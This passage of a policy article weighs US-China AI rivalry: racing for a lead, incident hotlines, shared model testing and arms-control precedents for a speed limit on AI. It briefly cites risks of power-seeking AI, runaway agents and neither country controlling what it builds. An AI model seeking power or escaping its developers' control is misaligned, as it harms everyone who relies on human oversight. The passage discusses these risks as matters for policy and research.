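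The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. Each government can therefore decide for itself what counts as a "major" action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, so the understanding would restrain something at least one side wants. The White House did put an earlier, narrower understanding in writing in November 2024, when it announced that Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

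None of these American or Chinese accounts contains a commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The deadlines that American companies accepted on December 3 do not bind China. The planned exchange of testing practices comes closest to the second level on Amodei's list, although telling a rival how one tests is a much weaker commitment than promising to test.

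### Racing to keep a national lead

Those who want the United States to stay ahead can also appeal to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the country time to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage. He thought it could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. Amodei similarly rejects a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

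Rendall and colleagues think that racing for such a lead carries three risks. One is that the United States loses, since at most one country can win. By itself this is a poor reason to slow down, because a slower country is even less likely to win. It is a better reason if China isn't racing yet and would start in response to an American sprint.

A race could also lead to war. Governments might let AI make military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, because people are too slow. Governments also can't count AI capabilities as they count planes, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. And a government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily reckless.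 But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The remaining risk is that neither country controls what it builds. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, diverts money and people from it, and encourages secrecy that makes joint safety work harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

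Rendall and colleagues' reply to Aschenbrenner is the best part of their paper. His plan works only if China doesn't attack first and Washington can intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

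In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

The argument that one country's lead makes AI development safer depends on that country being willing to use its lead to slow down. A country that only wants to stay ahead will consider every month of its lead too valuable to give up. A government could make the safety argument credible by stating in advance which danger signs would make it slow down and how many months it would give up.

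Rendall and colleagues don't rely on a global limit either. They doubt that restrictions could hold in the long run, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in countries researching safety together and giving away solutions they find alone. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this information did not require trusting Moscow, because the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks.

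### From a hotline to a limit

An incident channel and shared testing could build trust, but not necessarily the kind that a limit on pace requires. A government that warns its rival about runaway agents shows that it wants help containing them, but it may still intend to race.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would keep a promise to slow down, and will slow down itself only if that chance reaches two thirds. Suppose also that a government that would keep the promise reports 90 percent of serious incidents, and one that would cheat reports 60 percent. One report from Beijing raises Washington's trust to 60 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent, enough for Washington to slow down too. But if Washington discovers that Beijing hid the first incident, trust falls to 20 percent. And if a cheater would report 80 percent of incidents, because warning a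 rival is usually in its own interest, it takes six reports to reach two thirds.

Governments don't always warn each other of danger or answer each other's calls. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident in 1986 only after Sweden had detected the radiation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries had set up a defence hotline in 2008.

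The best precedent for moving from a hotline to a limit comes from 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. But the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments the previous October, probably did more than the hotline to bring about the ban. The Soviet nuclear arsenal also grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and 1986, so rival governments can have a working hotline and still be in a very fast arms race.

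A treaty's effect depends heavily on what it limits. The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union capped missile launchers, so both countries fitted more warheads to each missile. A cap on computing power could fail in the same way if developers got more out of each chip.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a verifiable slowdown. The 1987 treaty on these missiles is a more encouraging example because it banned a whole class of them and let inspectors visit the sites. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. But the United States accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and didn't leave the treaty until 2019. A five-year delay would be too long to respond effectively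 to a cheater whose lead doubles every eight months.

Shared testing has a stronger precedent than the incident channel. In 1958, five years before the test ban, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. Their work helped to establish what a treaty could cover. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. A speed limit on AI would require measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and American and Chinese scientists could work together on how to do that. Bessent's list of topics includes testing models before release, but not measuring this speedup.
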